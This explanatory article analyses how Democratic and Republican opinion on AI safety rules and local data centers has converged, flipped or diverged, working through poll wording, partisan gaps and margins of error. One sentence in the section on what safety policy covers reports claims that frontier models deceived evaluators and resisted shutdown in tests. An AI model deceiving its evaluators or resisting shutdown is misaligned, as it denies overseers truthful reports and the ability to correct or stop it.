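# How durable is bipartisan agreement on AI safety when public opinion shifts quickly?

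## What the agreement on AI safety consists of

AI safety policy consists of the rules and promises meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. In the United States, voters of both major parties favor the general idea by large margins. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

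In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted some 250 members of Congress by their public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. She classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Yet eleven months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to let states continue regulating AI.

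People use the phrase "bipartisan consensus" for all of this, sometimes with very little evidence. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks*, whose main evidence was a speech by President Joe Biden and some social media posts by Ivanka Trump, who held no office. The group conceded in the article that none of the bipartisan bills then before Congress looked likely to pass. It helps to know who agrees, and to what, before asking how long the agreement will last.

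### Four layers of agreement

Agreement on AI safety can mean that voters share a worry or support a particular measure, or that politicians take the same position in public or vote the same way. Each of these can exist without the others.

Shared worry about AI is the easiest form of agreement to find. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats seem more strongly worried, though. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People who share the worry can also disagree about the remedy and what they would give up to keep AI under control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that when AP-NORC's respondents rated other goals,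 Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more on the environment.

Majorities in both parties support requiring a government test for AI programs that make decisions about people's lives, for example in hiring or health care. In a summer 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said these programs should have to pass such a test before anyone uses them (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Respondents first read a briefing and the best arguments on each side, and most favored the test even though majorities found the industry's arguments convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. This is better evidence than a bare yes-or-no question gives, but the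 survey didn't expose respondents to party leaders or an advertising campaign. It also doesn't show how much they care about the issue. A voter may favor a test without basing their vote on it, which leaves politicians free to oppose it.

Mathur counted politicians' stated positions, and her labels are rough. After emailing members to check, she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". None of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation. Even so, the split in Congress is far wider than any in the Maryland poll. Some members do work with the other party, but they have achieved little. Leaders decide which bills reach the floor, so a bill with sponsors from both parties may not get a vote. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,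 were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. Ten days later, Nix (2026) wrote in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do.

Recorded votes look like the firmest evidence of the four, and the most cited is the Senate's 99–1 vote on July 1, 2025, for an amendment removing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans had put in that year's budget bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Axios (2025) reported that the Republicans who disliked the ban did so because they valued their own states' laws and because it put popular internet grants at risk. Senators could oppose the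 ban for any of these reasons without having a view on whether advanced AI might escape control.

The 99-1 count is also misleading. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed. Thom Tillis, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the ban. Later that day the Senate passed the bill on a party-line vote, which the law blog Inside Privacy recorded as 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie.

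Lawmakers can vote in line with public opinion without being motivated by it. In Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a team of pollsters wrote that "whatever motivated lawmakers" to strike the ban, they were in line with a wary public. That was true on the day of the vote, but if grants and state pride motivated lawmakers, a ban that spared the grants might have fared better with the same public.

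### What AI safety policy covers

Most AI safety proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. They ask for some mix of these things:

- Testing: the developer or an outside evaluator checks, before release, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it evades its operators' control.
- Incident reporting: the company must tell the government when something goes dangerously wrong.
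- Transparency: the company must publish its safety plan and its test results.
- Limits on release: a regulator may delay, restrict or block a model that it judges too risky.

Most Americans support each of these measures, though somewhat fewer support the strictest. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll, found 89% support for disclosure of test results, 89% for independent review, and 80% for federal power to block a risky system.

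Opponents of such rules argue that they would forfeit economic gains and cede ground to China. Supporters answer that frontier models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures people can manage today will become intolerable once such systems help run critical infrastructure. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents both arguments, though the institute is an advocacy group that favors safety rules. Its summary of the supporters' case also includes job losses and the demands of data centers, because the institute holds that these more immediate harms strengthen the case.

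Those are separate policies. Data centers house the many computers that train and run AI models, and the fights over them concern electricity bills, water, land and noise. Child-protection rules cover what chatbots may say to minors, and jobs policy covers layoffs and retraining. A lawmaker can be strict on one and relaxed on another. In late September 2026, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Voters who say "regulate AI" may be thinking of their power bills, and a poll that asks about AI in general cannot show whether they are.

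A rule's legal form matters as much as its content. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and a president or governor normally signs, and undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law requires a company to make, such as to test each new model before release, though some laws may penalize a company for breaking it. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. President Donald Trump asked Congress for a preemption statute in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). Preemption can come with strict federal standards or almost none, so supporting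 it does not show where a politician stands on safety.

### Gaps, swings and flips

To follow two parties over time takes a few plain measures. Let D be the share of Democrats who hold a view, and R the share of Republicans. The partisan gap, in percentage points, is

G = D − R

In AP-NORC's question about speed, the gap was G = 76 − 54 = 22. In the Maryland poll, it was G = 81 − 84 = −3, which is negative because support was higher among Republicans. A swing is the change in one group's share between two surveys that asked the same question. If the gap was G1 in the earlier survey and G2 in the later one, its change is G2 − G1, which equals the Democrats' swing minus the Republicans' swing.

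In a parallel swing, both parties' voters move in the same direction, and the gap stays the same only if they move equally far. In a flip, G changes sign because the party that was more inclined to a view becomes the less inclined. Polarization is an increase in the distance between the parties, regardless of which is more inclined to the view, so it is measured by the absolute value of G. The invented numbers below start from one survey and show three possible results of the next. They assume a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and nobody else.

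| Percent who want stricter AI rules | Democrats | Republicans | National average | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| Next survey, after a parallel swing | 55 | 65 | 60 | −10 |
| Next survey, after a flip | 50 | 40 | 45 | +10 |
| Next survey, after polarization | 30 | 60 | 45 | −30 |

Of the three shifts, only the parallel swing, which left the gap between the parties unchanged, shows up in the national average. In the flip, the average stays at 45 because support rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten points among Republicans. A ten-point Republican lead became a ten-point Democratic lead, so the gap changed by 20 points but the parties ended as far apart as they began. A flip therefore need not be polarization, although the two can happen together. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports a real flip,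 in which Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

### How to read a poll by party

The wording of a question can change the partisan gap as much as a year of politics does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans among likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch, a gap of 5 points. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers another of the institute's polls, in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favored a formal government review before release, a gap of 12 points. Republicans may have been less supportive of the review because it sounds like a government office, while an off switch sounds like part of a machine. Agree-or-disagree questions like the one about the off switch also tend to draw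 extra agreement, because some people say yes to whatever statement they are given.

The same caution applies to trends. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 percentage points. In AP-NORC's September figures, the gap was 22 points. Some of this apparent increase over four months may be real, but the two pollsters used different questions and panels, and a change in opinion can be measured reliably only when the question stays the same.

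The share of Americans who give a positive answer about AI depends partly on the answers a poll offers. Pew's long-running question asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 37% took the middle answer and only 9% chose the positive one, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported no middle answer to its question on whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% chose good.

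A "no opinion" or "not sure" option has a similar effect. Pew Research Center offered one in February 2026 when it asked about the pace of AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 16% chose it, while 63% said "too quickly". Excluding those who were unsure raises the 63% to 75%. If one party's voters are more often unsure, that party will look less worried even when its members who have a view are as worried as the other party's.

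Sampling error is also larger for each party than for the country as a whole. For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in early 2026, of whom 654 counted as Democrats and 510 as Republicans. The formula gives margins of about ±2.7 points for everyone, ±3.8 for the Democrats and ±4.3 for the Republicans. The gap between the parties is subject to both parties' errors, so its margin is ±5.8. The margin for a change in the gap between two such polls is about ±8, so a reported four-point change is usually noise. Real margins are wider still because pollsters weight their samples. For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, the formula gives ±2.1, but the published margin is ±2.9.

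How a poll recruits its respondents also matters. Roser used only polls that recruit at random, excluding opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random panel. The Maryland survey drew on opt-in panels, so its three-point Republican lead should count as a tie.

### A short timeline

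- December 2017: Members of both parties introduce the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set up a federal advisory committee on AI. It does not pass.
- July to October 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments on safety to the Biden White House. Biden then signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to share test results with the government.
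- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. He signs a narrower law a year later.
- December 2024: A House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats publishes 85 recommendations on AI.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against the ten-year ban on state AI regulation.
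- June 2026: Trump signs an executive order that adds some oversight of AI companies. A Republican and a Democrat in the House introduce a bill that joins national safety guidelines to preemption.
- November to December 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January. Two House Democrats and a Republican move to launch a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), while AI bills wait in committee.

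## How views of AI have moved in each party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In November 2021, when Pew first asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, 31% of Democrats said it did. The Republican share was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By the summer of 2023, 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In June 2025, the shares were 51% and 50%, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

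The parties moved together until 2023, in a parallel swing of roughly 15 points each. After that, Democrats rose another 5 points while Republicans fell 9. Only the first of these movements is visible in the national figure. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) it jumps from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the next summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. (The 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, so the starting point is a little less comparable than the rest.)

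Tech Brew called the 2025 result a consensus. It may have been, but the parties' levels of concern could also have matched only briefly while moving in opposite directions. Democratic concern had been rising for four years and Republican concern had been falling for two. If both trends had continued, Democrats would have been clearly more worried than Republicans a year later.

Pew asked again in June 2026, and 52% of all adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the answers by age but not by party, and the national figure doesn't show whether the parties differ. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which makes about 46% of adults Republicans and 49% Democrats. With that split, the national figure would be about 52% whether the share more concerned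 was 52% in each party or 62% among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. The age figures are only weak evidence of how each party moved, because concern rose from 47% to 55% in a year among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, but also rose slightly among people over 65.

### Confidence in the government: a flip worked in full

Confidence in the government changed much more clearly. In August 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. The wording was the same both times, with five answers from "a great deal" to "none" and a "not sure" option. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share in each party who answered "not too much" or "none".

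| Percent with little or no confidence | Democrats | Republicans | All adults | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 54 | 70 | 62 | −16 |
| February 2026 | 74 | 61 | 67 | +13 |
| Change | +20 | −9 | +5 | +29 |

The gap between the parties moved by 20 − (−9) = 29 points, but the two swings mostly cancel out in the national figure. Weighting each swing by its party's share of adults gives 0.49 × 20 + 0.46 × (−9), or about 5.7 points. Pew's published national figures differ by 5 points instead because of rounding and the few adults who lean to neither party.

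The parties switched positions without moving further apart, as the gap between them barely changed, from 16 points to 13. The national increase came entirely from the most negative answer, "none," which rose from 21% to 26% in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), while "not too much" stayed at 41%.

Whether sampling error could produce a change of this size depends partly on how many people Pew surveyed. It surveyed 5,410 adults the first time and 5,119 the second. If the party shares above hold for both samples, each survey included between 2,350 and 2,650 members of each party. The simple formula based on sample size gives a margin of error of about ±2.0 points for each party.

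This formula makes the party margins too small because it ignores weighting. For the full samples, it gives about ±1.3 and ±1.4, while Pew's published margin is ±1.6 in both years, up to a fifth wider. Adding a fifth to the party margins makes them ±2.4, which is close to what Pew Research Center (2025) published for groups of a similar size in the 2024 survey (±2.3 for 2,689 men and ±2.1 for 2,667 women).

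Margins from separate samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The gap in one survey depends on two party samples, and the change in the gap depends on four:

- Margin for one gap: √(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ ±3.4 points
- Margin for the change: √(4 × 2.4²) = ±4.8 points

The 29-point change is six times its margin of error. Each gap is also several times its own margin of error, so the flip in sign is meaningful, unlike a move from −1 to +1.

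These margins cover only random sampling error. The survey's cumulative response rate was 3%, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*), and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Some adults may also have changed party but not opinion between the two surveys. But nonresponse affects both surveys in much the same way, so most of its effect should cancel out in a comparison, and an enormous number of people would have to switch parties to produce 29 points.

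### Views of AI or views of the president?

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Each party had more confidence in the government when its own president was in office, which suggests that the answers depend as much on who is president as on views of AI.

The timing supports this. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked a differently worded question about trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust. Republicans had apparently overtaken Democrats in trust before that summer's fight in Congress over state AI laws. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans. Democrats had therefore not given up on regulation, since more of them trusted the EU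 to regulate AI than trusted the United States.

The parties differ less on questions that don't mention the government. In the February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. This 6-point gap was less than half the gap on government. On AI's effect on them personally, the gap was 4 points.

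In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, the parties differed far more over Trump's handling of AI policy than over AI safety. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results that names no pollster or sponsor, reports that 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. But 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, a gap of only 7 points. Republicans' views of Trump were also much less settled on AI than in general. While 77% approved of his work as president, 42% had no opinion of his AI policy.

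The president can't be the whole explanation, though. Pew also asked about confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a question that doesn't mention government. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the companies. By 2026, the shares were 65% and 53%. The national figure was 59% in both years, but the gap between the parties (Democrats minus Republicans) moved 13 points, from −1 to +12, well outside the margin of error of about 5. This doesn't count as a flip because the parties were nearly tied in 2024.

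One crude way to divide the 29 points is to attribute 13, the size of the move on companies, to a change in how the parties see the AI industry, and the other 16 to the change of president. The true split is uncertain because Trump's friendliness with some of the companies may also have affected the answers about them. A Democratic presidency would provide a better test, since the gap should turn negative again if the question mostly measures confidence in whoever is in office.

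Low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is weak evidence of which laws people want. A voter with no confidence might want a much stricter law, or might think any law would be useless. Even with a Republican president, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence, so distrust remains the majority view in both parties.

### Reputations of AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the most visible brands in America, shows a similar gap opening over the companies. In 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two years later the difference was 12 points, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. These gaps are measured in points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so it is a coincidence that OpenAI's 12 matches the 12 in Pew's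 question on companies.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is an exception. It ranked 15th overall, far above OpenAI at 68th, with a gap of 1 point between the parties. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may have won over Democrats and lost Republicans, offsetting the drift that affected the other companies. The score is not enough to tell whether this happened, but it does show that voters distinguish between AI companies.

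The Harris survey also found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The 9-point difference is better evidence of how each party feels now than of a swing in opinion, because people are poor judges of what they used to think. Pew's surveys also found little change, with the share of adults who were more excited than concerned going from 10% in June 2025 to 9% a year later.

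### Worry in 2026

In most polls by 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. A Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April found that 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. Independents were at least as negative as Democrats, at 64% unfavorable, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, so dislike of AI extends beyond Democrats. Independents were also closer to Democrats than to Republicans in a September YouGov poll, in which 45% of independents, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

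The 24-point gap in YouGov's poll is too wide to be sampling error. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters between September 18 and 21. If each party had 400 or 500 respondents, the margin of error for the gap would be 6 to 7 points before weighting. AP-NORC's poll a week later found a similar gap of 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast.

The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. These groups are ideological, so the figures can't be compared directly with results for Democrats and Republicans. On Pew's broader question about AI in daily life, by contrast, Republican concern fell after 2023.

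None of this has given either party a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party, while Labow reports that 39% trusted neither. Fox's result looks different, with 51% saying Democrats would handle AI better and 46% saying Republicans. But hardly anyone declined to choose, so the result mostly shows which party people choose when they pick one. The poll's margin of error was ±3 points, and Fox treated the result as a tie. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

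### Support for testing and review

The parties tend to differ less on specific rules than on how much they worry about AI. Support for testing also extends far beyond the people who are most afraid of it. Few Republicans called the risks very serious in YouGov's poll, yet 84% of Republicans supported a mandatory government test in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey. The two polls asked different samples about different things, but a 55-point difference is hard to explain by method. People can want a powerful product checked before it goes on sale without expecting a catastrophe.

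The poll that found 64% Republican support for government review before release came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Such a sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, by choosing which proposals to ask about, how to describe them, and which results to publish. The Maryland survey is a useful check because a university program ran it. It found even more Republican support, though for a test of a different kind of system.

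A July 2026 poll also found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a test designed by the government, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Yet Pew found that two-thirds of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well. These views are compatible if people want a test but doubt that the government will run it competently.

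A president would appoint the head of a real agency, and the flip in Pew's polling suggests that many voters would then judge the agency by that president. Polls about a hypothetical agency don't capture this effect, so they might overstate how steady support would be.

### Slowing down and competition with China

People asked only whether AI is developing too fast don't have to consider the downsides of slowing it down. Their answers change when they do, and the downside politicians mention most is losing ground to China. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*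 (Goddard, 2026).

Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to call it not too important or not at all important (29% to 14%). They were also more likely to say that China was ahead (43% to 30%). The parties disagree about how much leading matters, so news about who is ahead might not bring them together.

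Views on this question differ more by age than by party. Among adults under 30, 26% said that leading was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and older.

AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and Pew found that 54% consider American leadership highly important. If both polls describe the same population, at least 8% of Republicans hold both views, and the overlap could be much larger. These voters might support or oppose a safety rule depending on whether they hear about loss of control or about China. Trump has used the China argument, rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage.

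Democrats face less of a conflict. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated by Trump's opposition to AI regulation. She told the Associated Press that she couldn't see why China's efforts should stop Americans from being more humane about AI.

The same trade-off may explain part of the difference between the polls on testing and those on slowing down. A required test before release sounds like a modest delay, so people can favor it without accepting that China will get ahead. With a pause, that risk is hard to ignore. If this explanation is right, opponents of a testing law could try to persuade voters that it amounts to a slowdown. Judging by the Maryland survey, a general appeal to innovation isn't enough to do this.

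### Which opinions converged, flipped or stayed shared

The two parties' levels of general concern about AI in daily life converged between 2023 and 2025. The parties switched places on which had more confidence in the government to regulate AI. They began with similar levels of confidence in AI companies, then moved apart. Majorities in both parties want AI kept under human control, want safety put ahead of innovation, and support government testing. However, each of these shared opinions was measured in a single poll, with no earlier results by party for the same question, so the polls can't show how well the agreement has lasted.

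| Opinion | Earlier G | Latest G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | −13 (2023) | +1 (June 2025) | Converged |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | −16 (2024) | +13 (February 2026) | Flipped |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | −1 (2024) | +12 (February 2026) | Gap opened |
| Government should test AI that makes decisions about people | none | −3 (2025) | Shared |
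| Safety matters more than innovation | none | +7 (September 2026) | Shared |
| AI is developing too fast | none | +22 (September 2026) | Majority in both parties, much larger among Democrats |
| American lead in AI is extremely or very important | none | −20 (June 2026) | Divided |

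## How views of data centers have moved in each party

Americans' overall concern about AI barely changed between the summers of 2025 and 2026, but opposition to data centers rose sharply. When the news outlet Heatmap asked registered voters in August 2025 about a data center near where they live, 43% said they would support it and 42% said they would oppose it. A year later, 75% were opposed, including 61% who were strongly opposed. Heatmap used the same wording in all four surveys it ran over that year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The pollster Adam Carlson, whom Common Dreams quoted, could not recall opinion on any issue moving so fast.

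### Points per month

Three other series show a similar rise: Politico's *Poll* (2026), Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Dividing each swing by the number of months between surveys gives the monthly rate of change.

| Series | Location in the question | Opposed, earlier | Opposed, later | Points per month |
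|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | 2.8 |
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | 3.0 |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 2.4 |
| Annenberg | Their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 3.0 |

The differences between these rates mean little. Annenberg's 12-point change has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the true rate of change could be about 2 to 4 points a month.

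The first two series aren't fully independent, because Embold Research, which ran Heatmap's August 2026 poll, is an arm of Change Research. Their results fit together well. Local opposition was 26% in March 2025, 42% in August, 52% in December, 51% in February 2026, 65% in April, 70% in May and 75% in August. Much of the rise came in the spring of 2026, when Heatmap's figure rose 19 points in three months. It rose only 5 points in the next three. Some slowing was inevitable, because at the average rate everyone would have been opposed by May 2027.

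### Why pollsters get different levels

Annenberg and Heatmap polled within two months of each other, yet their figures differ by 14 points. Asking about a closer site can change the result by that much. In an April Change Research poll, 53% of voters opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed building them in their area, and 73% or 74% opposed building them on property near their home. FiftyPlusOne notes in *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* that support is also lower when one pollster asks about data centers "within 10 miles of your home" than when another asks about them "in your area".

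Distance can't explain all of the variation, since Politico specified three miles and got the lowest figure of the four. The answer options also matter. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. When Gallup first asked about the subject in March 2026, about 70% were opposed and 27% in favor, according to The Washington Times (2026), so hardly anyone was in the middle. Among people who took a side, 81% were opposed in Annenberg's poll and 72% in Gallup's. Opinion was therefore more lopsided in Annenberg's poll despite its lower headline figure, though that poll was also a few months later.

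Heatmap and Change Research poll registered voters, while Gallup and Annenberg poll all adults. This difference probably matters less. Adults under 30 are less likely to be registered and were the most opposed age group in Annenberg's poll, at 70%, so including unregistered adults should raise measured opposition.

Polls can find more support than opposition when they describe data centers more favorably. Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters what a data center does, then asked about building one in their community. Its report, published in May, found 49% in favor and 40% against, with 60% of Republicans in favor. Heatmap found 70% opposed that same month.

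### A parallel swing, with a gap

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans in every poll that reports both. The partisan gap ranges from 12 to 24 points.

Politico's July poll compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Heatmap gave net support (support minus opposition) of −43 for Republicans and −75 for Democrats. The 32-point difference can't be read as the partisan gap in opposition, because moving one percent of people from support to opposition lowers the net figure by two points. If about a tenth of each party was unsure, 67% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats were opposed, a gap of 16 points. Gallup's party split comes from The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026), and the University of Massachusetts's comes from Talking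 Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| Percent opposed to a local data center, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 75 | 63 | +12 |
| Change Research, April | 73 to 76 | 53 to 55 | about +20 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 69 | 54 | +15 |
| Politico, July (Harris and Trump voters) | 53 | 33 | +20 |
| University of Massachusetts, August | 76 | 52 | +24 |
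| Heatmap, August (estimated from net figures) | 83 | 67 | +16 |

Even Gallup's gap is larger than its margin of error, which would be about ±8 points with 300 people in each party. But showing that the parties have moved apart requires figures by party from two dates, not just a gap in one survey.

In Change Research's polling, support for building data centers nationally fell in both parties between December 2025 and April 2026, from 33% to 23% or 24% among Democrats and from 56% to between 47% and 52% among Republicans. The April figures are ranges because the survey tested two wordings. The gap between the parties was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April, a change well within the margin of error. In these polls, the parties were already far apart by the end of 2025 and may not have separated any further.

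Politico's series is the best evidence that the gap between the parties grew. In *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, Long and Blaeser (2026) reported that opposition had risen in both parties since January, but much faster among Democrats.

Heatmap's August figures establish only the direction of the change. Voters in its 2025 polling were evenly divided overall, so Republicans could have already been at −43 only if Democrats had strongly favored data centers, which no other poll suggests. Republicans must therefore have moved a long way too. Annenberg's 12-point national rise and its July split are consistent with either a growing gap between the parties or a steady one.

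It is about as certain as anything in polling that both parties' views of data centers have moved in the same direction. There is also certainly a gap between the parties, but the evidence that it opened during this shift comes mostly from Politico. The Spokesman-Review reported that data centers had bipartisan support as recently as 2023 in Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of them, when 69% of voters there said they would be comfortable with one in their community.

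### Power, water and secrecy

Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll said their main concern was the effect on resources such as water and electricity. The price of electricity seems to worry people most. In Change Research's December survey, 65% of voters were very concerned about what data centers' power use would do to energy prices, compared with 51% for local resources such as water and land. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 38% of Americans say data centers make home energy costs worse, while 6% say they improve them.

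The worry has a basis. Data centers use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). Connecting them to the grid also takes new power lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that regulators had approved in seven states in 2024 solely to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities spread more than 95% of that across all their customers.

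Individual bills are weaker evidence. One New York resident quoted by NationofChange paid $250 in October 2025 and $529 the following July, but some of the increase may be due to summer air conditioning.

Republicans and Democrats who oppose data centers explain their opposition in much the same words. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that when the University of Virginia asked opponents for their reasons, "water" and "power" were the most common words in both parties. Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans. In the Massachusetts survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise.

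Distrust of the companies is harder to measure, but it clearly stems from secrecy. Developers often choose sites and negotiate tax breaks in confidence, so residents may hear about a project only after officials have committed to it. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, argues that the usual threat to build elsewhere is less persuasive to these residents because they expect few of the jobs. Construction unions are friendlier to data centers because building them provides steady, well-paid work.

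### Politicians catch up

Local officials acted first. Miklian counted 603 local data center restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement, and restrictions then became more frequent in neighboring counties.

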